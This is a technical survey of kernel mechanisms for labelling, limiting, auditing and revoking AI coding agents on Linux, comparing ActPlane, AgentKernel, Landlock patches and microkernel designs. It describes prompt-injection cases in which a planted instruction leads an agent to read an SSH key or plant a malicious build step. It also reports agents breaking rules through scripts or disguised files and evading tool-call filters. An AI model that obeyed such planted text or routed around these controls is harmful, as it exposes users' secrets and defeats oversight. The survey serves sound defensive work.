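|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `build.toml` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write `build.toml` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
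| Read the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write the tests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read the SSH key | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read Bob's payroll | No | Yes | No | No |

The ceiling protects Alice's key, and the limits of her account protect Bob's payroll from the launcher's mistake. AppContainer similarly intersects a user's permissions with a program's, but this ceiling applies to a single session.

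If the agent tries to start a second helper with the ceiling {read tests, write tests}, the kernel refuses, because a new ceiling has to fit inside the agent's own and the agent may not write the tests, even though Alice may. So no chain of sub-agents, however long, can perform an operation that the first agent couldn't.

The subset rule has to hold for the whole session, so if Alice takes "read tests" away from the agent, the tester must lose it too. Similarly, in Liedtke's memory operations, a program can share a page of memory with the same access rights or fewer, and when it later withdraws the page, the kernel removes it from every program that received it directly or indirectly.

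If Bob later gives Alice access to the payroll, her agent gets access at the same moment, because the mistaken entry is still in its ceiling. The launcher can prevent this by removing from the initial ceiling whatever Alice can't do herself. The kernel also has to check any open file that another process passes to the agent. Otherwise, a careless program could give the agent the key.

Some harnesses already have a weaker version of the subset rule. Barbaste and colleagues found that in the harness OpenCode, a sub-agent inherits only its parent's deny rules. A sub-agent could therefore have a permission that its parent was never granted, as long as the parent's settings don't explicitly deny it.

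### Removing one part at a time

If the specification is really minimal, removing any part should make some task fail.

| Part removed | What goes wrong | Task that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Actor identifier | The log can't show whether the agent or the tester changed `build.toml` | Recording |
| Delegator | An agent with its own account keeps its access after Alice loses hers | Choosing an account |
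| Authority ceiling | The agent reads the SSH key | Restricting |
| Session identifier | Alice can't stop the build repair without stopping her other agents too or hunting for sub-agents | Stopping |
| Trusted launcher | A program gives itself another agent's label, and the log names the wrong actor | Recording |
| Inheritance | The agent starts `cat` as an unlabelled child, which prints the key | Restricting |
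| No removal | The agent drops its label and then opens the key | Restricting |
| Narrowing only | The agent starts a helper with a wider ceiling than its own | Delegating |
| Readable label | The log and local services can identify only UID 1000 | Recording |
| Revocation as a unit | A process that Alice overlooks continues to work | Stopping |

The delegator field is redundant while the agent runs under UID 1000. It becomes necessary when the agent has its own account or runs a set-user-ID program that switches to another account. The login UID almost serves this purpose, but processes in containers and system services often have no login UID.

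Alternatively, each label could store the parent's actor identifier instead of the session identifier. The kernel would then find the session by following these links up to the first agent, but this only replaces one field with another of the same size. Liedtke admits in a footnote that nobody can prove a set of kernel concepts minimal, because there is no agreed measure and one set can always emulate another. The specification is therefore minimal only in the sense that no part can be removed without adding something comparable.

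The trusted launcher is needed for attribution. If any process could choose its own actor identifier, Alice could edit a file and blame the agent. Restriction alone doesn't need a trusted launcher. Landlock, for example, works without one.

Users would probably most like to delete the rule that ceilings only narrow. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call it a basic difficulty that an agent's plan is often incomplete when a person delegates authority to it. PORTICO's agents finished far less work when they couldn't request more access. Under the rule, an agent that finds it needs another file must wait while Alice approves a new session with a wider ceiling and the harness resumes its work there. Letting the launcher widen a running session would be less clumsy, and it is defensible because everybody already trusts the launcher. But under the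 stricter rule, an investigator who knows a session's first ceiling knows the most that any process in it could ever do.

Linux control groups can already do the killing that the last rule requires, but they give other services no way to detect that Alice has withdrawn her permission. That is why the registry proxy needed a separate notice at 14:10. With session identifiers, the proxy could query the kernel before forwarding each request to check whether the session is still live.

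An expiry time didn't make the list, because the launcher can set a timer and revoke the session when it runs out.

### Attahri's credential, and what a kernel can verify

Attahri proposes a credential with five parts: actor, delegator, scope, confirmation and provenance. Actor and delegator correspond to fields in the label, and scope corresponds to the ceiling. The list has no session identifier, so it is unclear how Alice would revoke just one of two similar jobs she has given to the same agent.

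Confirmation is whether a person approved the action, and provenance is where the request came from. Alice would want both in her records, but a kernel can't establish either. The table separates what the kernel can check from what it has to accept from other programs, and also includes the purpose of the task.

| Claim | What the kernel can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which labelled process made the request | Which model chose the action |
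| Delegator | That a process under Alice's account asked for the session | That Alice herself asked |
| Scope | That the operation is inside the ceiling | That the ceiling suits the task |
| Confirmation | Which program reported an approval | That a person gave it and understood it |
| Provenance | The parent processes, and the files that the process opened | Which sentence led to the action |
| Purpose | Nothing | The launcher's description |

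A field that the kernel can't verify may mislead readers if it sits beside fields that the kernel can verify. An administrator who reads "confirmed: yes" in a kernel record will tend to believe it, although the kernel only copied it from the harness. Even a true confirmation can be weak evidence, since the human testers in Anthropic's comparison stopped few dangerous commands. Approvals are better kept in the log of the program that collected them, under the session identifier, so that a reader can see where each claim came from.

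Information can influence a decision without granting authority, a distinction from Zhou and Zhang that helps with provenance. In one of their examples, an assistant prepares a report for an approved recipient. A trusted directory may help it find the recipient's address, but the directory can't be used to authorize sending the report to anyone else. Similarly, a record that Alice's agent read a certain web page may be a reason to refuse a request, but it should never be a reason to allow something outside the ceiling.

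*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that an agent's identity must also depend on its goal, skills, tools, model or context, because changing any of these can make it behave quite differently. That is true, and a good reason to log such changes. But if they also changed the agent's identity, Alice's agent would become a different actor each time it read a file into its context, and she would no longer have a stable name to revoke. The kernel also can't check which model answered on a remote server.

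Sharma and Shah take a more moderate position. They would map each agent to a stable operating-system principal for ownership and attribution, and keep the details of its identity in metadata above the kernel. They also complain that Linux has no concept of "delegation for a specific goal". The label would let Linux represent the delegation, but the goal would stay in the launcher's log.

### AgentKernel's four services

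Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a much larger system. Despite its name, it doesn't replace the operating system's kernel. It is a layer between agents and that kernel, and all of an agent's traffic with its model, its tools and its stored memory is supposed to pass through it. Four services check this traffic:

- The identity service holds the agent's private signing key. The agent can request a signature but never receives the key. A remote registry signs an identity card that ties the agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs.
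- The perception service tags incoming text with its origin and passes it through a series of filters that look for planted instructions.
- The cognition service labels each item in the agent's memory according to how trustworthy and how secret its sources are.
- The execution service checks each tool call and works out which files and network addresses the tool needs. It then has the ordinary kernel enforce that list on the tool and its child processes.

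The access rule is again an intersection:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

The sets contain what the developer declared, what the operator granted and what the current context permits. A sub-agent's maximum has to fit within its parent's, its identity card can't outlast the parent's, and revoking the parent invalidates every agent below it. These rules closely resemble the ones above, but the formula has no separate term for the rights of the person the agent is working for. If an operator grants payroll access to an agent that Alice and Bob share, the agent keeps that access while working for Alice unless a context rule removes it.

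Most of AgentKernel fails Liedtke's test for inclusion in the host kernel, and Zou and colleagues don't propose putting all of it there. A signing service under a separate account can hold the keys, provided that the host kernel reliably identifies the requesting agent, which it can do with a readable label. The text filters and memory labels deal with language, which the host kernel can't interpret.

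Zou and colleagues state that AgentKernel's mediation is incomplete if an agent still has its own credentials or direct access to files, and they leave it to the deployer to prevent this. On Alice's machine, an agent with UID 1000 has both by default, so AgentKernel would need a separate account, a sandbox or something like the proposed label underneath it.

The proposal still has little evidence to support it. It contains no performance measurements or machine-checked proofs, and users would have to trust two language-model classifiers, among other components. Zou and colleagues acknowledge all of this and ask whether the system could work without one of the classifiers.

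### A background service with its own account

Suppose the agent asks the system's job scheduler to publish a package at 14:45. The scheduler runs under its own account and started long before the session, so its processes have no label.

If the label is readable, the scheduler can identify the requester. It stores the session identifier with the job and later has the launcher start the job under the same label. If Alice has revoked the session by 14:45, the kernel refuses to run the job. This meets Zhou and Zhang's requirement for delayed work that permission must still hold when the effect occurs, not only when the agent requests it.

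Labels work only if services such as the scheduler act on them. A service that ignores labels is still a confused deputy, and the log still shows only the service. The safe response is to leave such services out of the agent's ceiling so that the agent can't connect to them. Until their developers add support for labels, an agent might have to do without Docker, the scheduler and many other services.

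Researchers have paid little attention to this case. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) places only two papers in its category on how a service learns which person and which chain of delegation are behind a request. One of them shows formally that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it. A service that drops the label would undermine the local record in much the same way.

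### An agent without a label

If Alice downloads a new harness and starts it directly from her shell, the launcher is not involved. The agent has UID 1000 and no label, and the kernel treats it as it does today.

An administrator could have the kernel start known harnesses through the launcher. That would catch the popular products but miss a hundred-line script that Alice wrote. No kernel rule can recognise every program that chooses its next step from a language model's reply. A missing label therefore means only that nobody declared the process to be an agent, so an investigator can't treat it as proof that a person acted.

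Inheritance prevents a labelled agent from directly starting an unlabelled one. But a command the agent added to Alice's shell startup file would later run without a label. The ceiling should therefore exclude startup files, even if including her whole home directory would be more convenient.

### A model on a remote server

Most coding agents already run only the harness on Alice's machine, while the provider runs the model remotely. The label applies to the harness and its child processes, so the access rule works the same wherever the model runs. The provider could replace the model mid-session without changing the ceiling.

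Labeling the agent gets harder if the harness runs elsewhere too and reaches Alice's machine through SSH. The login service then starts a shell for UID 1000, as it would for Alice herself. To create the right label, this service has to act as a launcher, and the remote agent has to present a credential that identifies it. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* proposes a suitable one, built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. The user issues this credential, which contains the AI system's own identity. The login service could check it and translate it into a label with a new session identifier. The kernel would have to trust that translation, as it already trusts the login service to check Alice's key.

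### A browser that is already logged in

Alice's browser is logged in to her mail, her bank and her company's systems. If her agent takes control of the browser through an extension and clicks "Pay", the browser sends the request under Alice's login. On her machine, the payment is one more encrypted message from an unlabeled process that she started.

Labelling the browser doesn't solve the problem, because the label can't separate Alice's clicks in one tab from the agent's in another. The ceiling could block the bank's address entirely, but it can't let the agent read a statement while forbidding a payment on the same site. That check has to happen where the web request is still readable. Zhou and Zhang describe one such system, ceLLMate, which intercepts the browser's requests before they leave.

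The kernel can help by keeping the agent's browser separate from Alice's. The ceiling can deny the agent access to Alice's browser profile and to the connection through which programs control her browser. The launcher can then start a second browser for the agent, with a label and a fresh profile that has no stored logins. This protects Alice's accounts until she logs the agent in to one of them. After that, the site can't distinguish the agent from Alice unless it accepts a token that names both.

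### System calls and intentions

The most common objection to a kernel mechanism is that the important differences between agent actions don't appear in system calls. A file write that follows from sound reasoning and one that follows from a planted instruction are the same call with the same arguments. Zou and colleagues call enforcement at that level "semantically blind" and compare it to a network packet filter, which can't detect a malicious database query inside a packet.

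A kernel would judge an agent's reasons badly, but neither the ceiling nor the record depends on them. If the SSH key is outside the ceiling, the kernel refuses to open it, whether the agent was following a planted instruction, had misread an error message or had a good reason. The log shows that the agent changed `build.toml` for Alice in session 17, and that record is accurate whatever led to the change.

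A better version of the objection is that someone has to set the ceiling by translating "fix the build" into a set of files and network addresses, and that does require understanding what Alice wants. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture separate from Sharma and Shah's work, includes a similar delegation record with limits, lineage and revocation. It describes the exact translation from authority and intent to enforceable constraints as an open research problem. Zhou and Zhang survey several attempts, including Conseca, which derives a policy only from context designated as trusted. The launcher could use such a tool before the agent has read anything from strangers. If the policy is wrong, the agent either fails at its work or has more access than it needs, but the planted sentence can't change the policy afterwards.

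Intent also matters inside the ceiling, where the kernel doesn't enforce it. A ceiling made of separate operations can let an agent read a document and connect to a server, but it can't express a rule against sending that document to that server. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat access to a document and permission to transmit it as separate decisions. Some research systems track where data flows, with the drawback that their labels spread from file to file, as AgentLoupe's do. Some services also try to account for the user's intent. CSAgent, another system in the survey, runs one as part of the operating system, and its decisions depend on how well it models each application and extracts the context.

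`build.toml` is the most awkward example because the agent must be able to write to it to do its job. If a planted instruction leads the agent to add a line that downloads and runs an attacker's program during the build, the kernel allows the write because it is within the ceiling. When the agent runs the build, the attacker's program inherits the label and can't open the key. But when Alice runs the build herself the next morning, the program starts under UID 1000 without a label and can read everything she can. To prevent this, she can review the change first or have the launcher start her own builds under a ceiling too.

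## Building the primitive on existing systems

A developer could approximate the label today with ordinary programs, add code at the kernel's existing security hooks, change the kernel itself, or use a different kind of kernel. In general, approaches that change more of the system make the label harder to bypass, but Alice would have to wait longer for them.

Sharma and Shah describe four ways to combine support for agents with an existing operating system:

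- A runtime made of ordinary programs is portable and easy to revise, but an agent can bypass it if it can reach a tool or the network by another path.
- An extension of the operating system, with agents as recognised principals, is harder to bypass. It also complicates the kernel, gives attackers more code to attack and ties the work to one system.
- A control plane for a cluster keeps identities and policies in a central service, while restricted programs on each machine do the work. This suits an organisation's rules, but every machine still needs a local mechanism to enforce them.
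- In the long run, the agent layer could take over higher-level duties such as scheduling tasks, while the kernel keeps memory, drivers and file systems.

Their paper proposes an architecture and criteria for judging it, but does not present a working system. As a compromise, they recommend using existing kernel hooks. The table splits their second option into three routes and adds the microkernel, which they do not consider.

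| Route | What Alice must trust | What is enforced | Where it runs | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker over accounts and sandboxes | The kernel and the broker | Limits of the account and sandbox | Linux, macOS and Windows, with separate code for each | None for a complete broker |
| eBPF programs at security hooks | The kernel, the loaded programs and whoever may load more | Rules on the operations that have hooks | Linux with this feature enabled | 1.9% to 8.4% for ActPlane |
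| New Linux Security Module | The kernel, including the module | Label and ceiling at the security hooks | Linux kernels built with the module | None for agents |
| Core kernel change | The kernel | Potentially the whole specification | Kernels that adopt it | None |
| Capability-based microkernel | A small kernel and the services that hold policy | All access, through capabilities | New systems; existing programs need adapting | None for agents |

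### A broker made of ordinary programs

The launcher could be a service running under its own account. To start Alice's agent, it would create a control group, have a helper restrict itself with Landlock, and record that the group belongs to her build repair task. A local service could then get a caller's process ID from the kernel, look up its control group, and ask the broker whose work the caller is doing. A process ID can be reassigned to another process between those steps, but newer Linux kernels can return a stable handle to the process instead.

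This provides most of the ceiling, its narrowing for sub-agents and termination of the whole group. Recording is weaker because Linux audit records don't include the control group, so someone has to match them to the broker's log afterwards. Sharma and Shah identify the same gap on Linux and Windows and want the agent layer to pass a stable identifier into every tool process and log. On Windows, their broker would combine restricted tokens, job objects and the system's event tracing.

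*Quine*, which gives each agent its own process, demonstrates a small part of this approach. Its host program is about 3,100 lines of Go, and it gives the model four tools: `sh`, `fork`, `exec` and `exit`. When an agent's context fills up, it can save notes and call `exec`, which replaces the program in memory but keeps the process ID, so the agent loses its conversation but keeps its identity. But the same call can also run an entirely different program, which then has the agent's process ID.

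In one run, an agent that had only eight turns to search 1,000 files delegated the work, and the run grew to 36 sessions on three levels. In another test, which involved finding passages in long texts, agents that renewed themselves with `exec` succeeded on all eight samples, while loading the full text at once failed on five. These runs show that the design works, but they included no performance benchmarks or attacks. The paper also says that agents can't access each other's memory without an explicit arrangement, but Alice would get less isolation than that, because on Linux a process can sometimes attach as a debugger to another process of the same user.

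### ActPlane's rules

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensively tested of the systems that enforce rules for agents inside the kernel. The study began with instruction files from 64 popular software projects, which contained 1,361 instructions that required, forbade or set conditions on an agent's actions. The kernel could enforce 607 of them (45%) at its hooks, because they concerned commands, file access or network connections. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or style.

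Many of the instructions were too vague to enforce as written. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify the test command. Among instructions that software could check, 74% required knowledge of the project or the current task. ActPlane therefore lets an agent, which has already read the project, write the rules.

A rule has a source, an operation, an effect, an optional condition and an explanation. Two rules for Alice, adapted from the paper's examples, might look like this:

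```text
source AGENT = exec "harness"

rule protect-keys:
  block open "/home/alice/.ssh/**" if AGENT
  because "The build repair does not need these keys."

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "make" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/build.toml"
  because "Run make test after the latest change."
```

The first line labels any process that runs the harness program. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, while `kill` ends the process afterwards, so a write that triggers `kill` may already have changed the file. A third effect, `notify`, allows the operation and sends the agent a message. The second rule requires a test to have passed since the latest change to `build.toml`.

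Enforcement works as follows:

1. A privileged program compiles the rules into tables and loads them into the kernel before the agent starts.
2. The kernel code stores labels for processes, files and network endpoints, with one bit per label in a 64-bit number.
3. The labels spread when a process starts a child, runs a program, reads, writes or connects.
4. At each hook, the code compares the labels and past events with the rules, then applies the effect.
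5. The harness passes the rule's explanation to the model.

In ActPlane, each process belongs to a policy domain. A child domain inherits its parent's rules and can add more, but can't remove any. An agent can propose additions while it runs, and kernel code rejects any that would weaken an inherited rule. This resembles the subset rule for ceilings, except that ActPlane normally allows anything its rules don't forbid, while a ceiling refuses anything it doesn't list.

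Zheng and colleagues say that bugs in the compiler and loader can weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems too generous, because these programs also prepare the initial policy, and a mistake could leave out the rule that protects the key. The paper is also unclear about labels. It says that child processes inherit them, but also that starting a fresh subprocess clears them when too many accumulate. Inherited safety labels are supposed to be exempt from removal, so a reviewer should test whether a fresh subprocess keeps them.

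ActPlane also can't recognise every equivalent action. A rule against `git commit` misses commits made with a custom Git client, although that client's file writes and connections remain visible in the kernel.

### ActPlane's experiments

For the main experiment, a language model generated 190 traces of coding work from 38 rules. The agent complied in 76 traces and broke a rule in 114, sometimes through a script or a harmless-looking file. The researchers replayed each trace, let an agent continue for up to five steps, and had a language model judge the outcome.

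| System | Where it checks | Violations corrected, of 114 | Errors on compliant traces, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | Tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | Tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tools | Tool call | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | Kernel | 86 | 18 |

All the systems performed similarly on direct violations, but the three that check tool calls caught almost nothing when a harmless-looking file hid the forbidden action. This is further evidence that enforcement belongs below the tool layer.

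"Corrected" means that the agent complied in the end, so the table doesn't measure prevention alone. ActPlane detected nearly as many violations without explanations as with them (75.4% against 77.2%), but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% when it received explanations. A bare "Permission denied" can protect Alice's key, but the agent may waste time or try another way in. If the kernel enforces a ceiling, the launcher should tell the agent what to do when it reaches a limit.

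Detection rose to 94.7% after the researchers showed the rule-writing agent its misses and let it revise its rules once. They reused the same traces, so the higher figure is not a fair estimate for new work.

ActPlane also ran on 361 safety tasks for office and personal assistants. The unprotected agent acted unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped the harm in 78 of those. The 28 it missed included some uploads and database changes inside services that its hooks don't cover. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. A model wrote the rules from the task description alone, before the agent started. The requested work in these tasks itself required something unsafe, so the description often revealed the danger. The test therefore provides little evidence of how ActPlane would handle the sentence planted in Alice's software documentation, which would not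 be in her request.

ActPlane raised the score for following the user's request by 9.9 points on 21 coding tasks, which were chosen because their checklists contained rules the kernel could enforce. It raised the compliance score by only 2.8 points, which is odd for a system designed to enforce compliance.

The overhead was 1.9% on replayed agent work and 6.5% on a Linux kernel build, both with 32 rules. With 100 rules, it stayed below 8.4%. Opening a file took 13.40 microseconds with 100 rules instead of 0.58, but programs spend most of their time on other things. No rule fired during these measurements, and each longer workload ran only three times per setting.

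ActPlane makes the ceiling and its inheritance look practical on an ordinary Linux kernel. It doesn't supply the rest of the label, and its rules have no field for the delegator or the session. A developer could add a session number to the same kernel tables, but other services and the audit log would also have to use it.

### Applying Landlock rules from eBPF

A smaller proposal would address agents that Alice starts without a launcher. *BPF interface for applying Landlock rulesets*, a series of 20 patches that Suess posted on 7 April 2026, lets an eBPF program apply an existing set of Landlock rules to another program as it starts. A program normally uses Landlock to restrict itself, which is awkward if the program is at the end of a chain of shells and wrappers, because restrictions applied too early also affect the programs in between.

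An administrator would create the rules in the usual way and place them in a table inside the kernel. When Alice starts her harness, an eBPF program would identify the executable file, fetch the rules and attach them to the new program's credentials before that program runs. The eBPF program could control when the rules are applied but couldn't read or change them. Landlock would still enforce them.

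The patches can also stop the new program from gaining privileges when it later starts other programs. By design, this restriction does not apply when the new program itself starts, so a set-user-ID program can still switch accounts once.

Suess reported that all the tests passed. The first reply asked him to rebase the patches on the eBPF developers' branch and resubmit them, and warned that reviewers would need time, but neither approved nor rejected the design. If maintainers accept it, the kernel could cap the authority of known harnesses without their cooperation, but the agent would still have no name of its own in the audit log.

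### A security module for agents

A Linux Security Module could also store the name. Linux lets each module reserve space in a process's credentials, which child processes inherit. The audit log already has a field for security labels, and a service can request the label of a process that connects to it. A new module could therefore use existing mechanisms to implement much of the specification. But Linux can't load such a module into a running kernel, so somebody has to build it into the kernel that Alice's distribution ships.

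On 11 March 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced plans for a Linux security module for AI agents in the mailing-list thread *rust: lsm: introduce safe Rust abstractions for the LSM framework*. The module would hold each agent's identity in its credentials and apply a manifest of what that agent may do. The manifest would cover files and network destinations, and limit how many generations of child processes the agent may start. The module would also check for threats before a program runs.

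The code under review was groundwork for writing security modules in Rust, with a sample module to test it. Reviewer Alice Ryhl asked who was supposed to use it. Paul Moore, who maintains the kernel's security-module layer, objected to example modules and pointed to earlier work and to the guidance for new modules. Lindsey agreed to study both and to resubmit the groundwork together with the real module. It is unclear whether a revised version followed. The announcement doesn't mention a delegator, so the module might identify an agent without recording whom it works for.

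The history of another module, TSEM, suggests that the wait could be long. Its developers, who describe it as a framework for generic security modelling, first submitted it around the end of 2022. In *A formal request for process clarifications*, sent on 15 December 2025, Dr. Greg (2025) asked Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on Linux, how the process for new modules was supposed to work. The team complained that TSEM had received little review in three years and was prepared to take the matter to the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board.

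Torvalds (2025) answered that developers who couldn't convince the security-module maintainers wouldn't convince him. He thought Linux already had too many of these modules, and that their diversity had turned into "too much confusion" years ago. He suggested that people standardise on existing security models.

TSEM may not have deserved acceptance, and new modules do get in. Landlock entered the kernel in 2021 after about five years of revisions. But a developer who proposes a module only for agents should expect to be asked why an existing one can't do the work.

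### An identifier in the core kernel

A change to the core kernel would store the label beside the login UID and add it to the audit code, so the label would not depend on which security modules a distribution enables. The closest precedent is the audit container ID, which was meant to do far less than the agent label. It would only appear in audit records and would not restrict anything.

The discussion began by 2015, when Moore proposed a container number, similar to the login UID, that user programs would set and the kernel would carry. He agreed that containers were a concept of user space (the programs outside the kernel) and called existing audit tokens "necessary evils". Eric Biederman, another kernel developer, replied that the proposal made no sense until somebody defined a container. He asked whether every browser tab would count as one, and whether an ordinary user could claim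 to be any container. He also objected that developers would have to change every program that creates containers.

In October 2017, the proposal *Audit Kernel Container IDs* accepted the first point and stated that the kernel "knows nothing" of containers. It proposed letting the program that manages containers register each one. An early draft included a new Linux capability for managing containers, and a critic asked how that capability could exist if containers didn't. Another participant observed that the audit system needed a permanent identifier for a tree of processes, rather than anything specific to containers. Some secure versions of Unix had offered such an identifier decades earlier.

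The patches changed a good deal over the next three years:

| Date | Dispute or change |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Biederman (2018) rejects a way to read the number because its name doesn't show that it is only for auditing |
| July 2019 | In the thread *audit: add container id* (2019), Moore trusts only administrators of the whole machine to set the number, not administrators of a user's private namespace |
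| Version 7 | Container managers in private namespaces can get permission; the kernel tracks owners and nesting |
| Version 9 | The kernel prevents reuse of a number while old records may still refer to it |
| January 2021 | Version 11 has 11 patches, which add 1,295 lines across 20 files |

Briggs (2021) lists the changes in the cover letter for version 11, *audit: implement container identifier*. Several dealt with problems other than defining a container. For instance, an incoming network packet may belong to no process, so the record had to list every container that shared the network. The patches also lost approvals after each large change, because reviewers who had accepted earlier code had to review the new version. The patches apparently never entered the main Linux kernel.

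The agent label addresses the objections about false claims and reuse by relying on a trusted launcher and kernel-assigned numbers. It also avoids the problem of defining an agent, because it marks only processes that somebody has declared to be agents.

Other objections still apply. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Briggs said there were almost as many definitions of a container as users. A reader discussing LWN's *Containers as kernel objects* (2019) pointed out that any concrete kernel object would favour one definition. They asked whether the number would identify a single container or a pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes manages together. The same question applies to a harness that runs several sub-agents in one process.

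In February 2026, Christian Brauner proposed letting security modules attach data to namespaces. Moore replied that developers generally don't add to the security-module interface unless something uses the addition, as quoted by Salaün (2026) in the thread *security: add LSM blob and hooks for namespaces*. Salaün then posted a proposal for Landlock to use Brauner's addition. An agent label would probably also need something inside the kernel that uses it, and a promised harness wouldn't meet that requirement.

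Given this history, Linux looks unlikely to adopt the full label as a single change soon. Smaller pieces are more likely to be accepted, especially if they extend Landlock or the audit system and are useful without AI. For example, a number identifying all processes started under a particular grant would also help people who run build servers or untrusted downloads. It would probably face fewer objections if it were described that way than if it were called an agent ID.

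### A capability-based microkernel

The most radical approach is to replace the existing kernel. Foundation, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys, argues for this in *The Ideal OS For AI Is A Message-Passing Microkernel* (2026). In its design, an agent must send a structured request, such as "merge this change", to a separate service rather than simply use its user's session. A policy service then decides whether to allow the request or ask a person.

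Foundation's own microkernel, KeyOS, has roughly 9,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Linux, so a serious team could review all of it. But a small kernel doesn't make the rest of the system trustworthy. If the policy service processes a request incorrectly or the screen shows the wrong payment details, the kernel will still deliver the approval. The article offers no measurements, and Foundation sells the device that runs KeyOS.

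Alice's compilers, editor and Git were written for much larger systems, so she would need compatible versions or a Linux virtual machine on top. Inside that virtual machine, all the problems with UID 1000 would return. She could more easily keep her computer and use a separate device for a few important approvals, such as making payments or signing a software release. Foundation intends its Passport device for roughly this role. This approach doesn't require changes to Linux, but it wouldn't label the agent's ordinary file edits.

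### Which of these systems work today

| System | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | Working runtime | Feasibility runs |
| ActPlane | Working and open source | Tests of compliance, safety and speed |
| Landlock rules from eBPF | Patches for comment | Functional tests |
| Lindsey's module | Plan with posted groundwork | None for the module |
| KeyOS | System for a hardware device | No published agent tests |
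| AgentKernel; Sharma and Shah's system | Designs | No performance measurements |

### A checklist for products

The phrase "operating-system support for agents" could describe anything in these tables. A buyer can use a test project, a decoy key and administrator access to the audit log to find out what a product does.

1. Edit one file by hand and have the agent edit another. The system's records should distinguish the two edits and show whom the agent worked for.
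2. Run two tasks with the same agent at once. If both have the same identity, the product identifies programs, not grants of authority.
3. Ask the agent to read the decoy key with its file tool, a shell command and a script it has just written. All three attempts should fail.
4. Start a sub-agent and have it request something its parent may not do. Also check whether the parent can give it fewer rights than its own.
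5. Look for the policy, the approval settings and the log. The agent should not be able to change any of them from its own account.
6. Have the agent schedule a job or start a container. The new process should keep the agent's limits and identity, or the request should fail.
7. Withdraw access while the agent has a file open and holds a network token. Record how long each continues to work.
8. Stop the product's background service during a task. Find out whether the limits stay in place or the agent suddenly has full access.
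9. Ask who writes the rules and what they read first. A model that writes them after reading a stranger's web page may have followed instructions on that page.
10. Ask for overhead measurements with rules that actually fire, and for the number of harmless actions the product blocked.
11. Check whether the feature is on by default, a preview or a proposal, and whether the vendor calls it a security boundary in writing.
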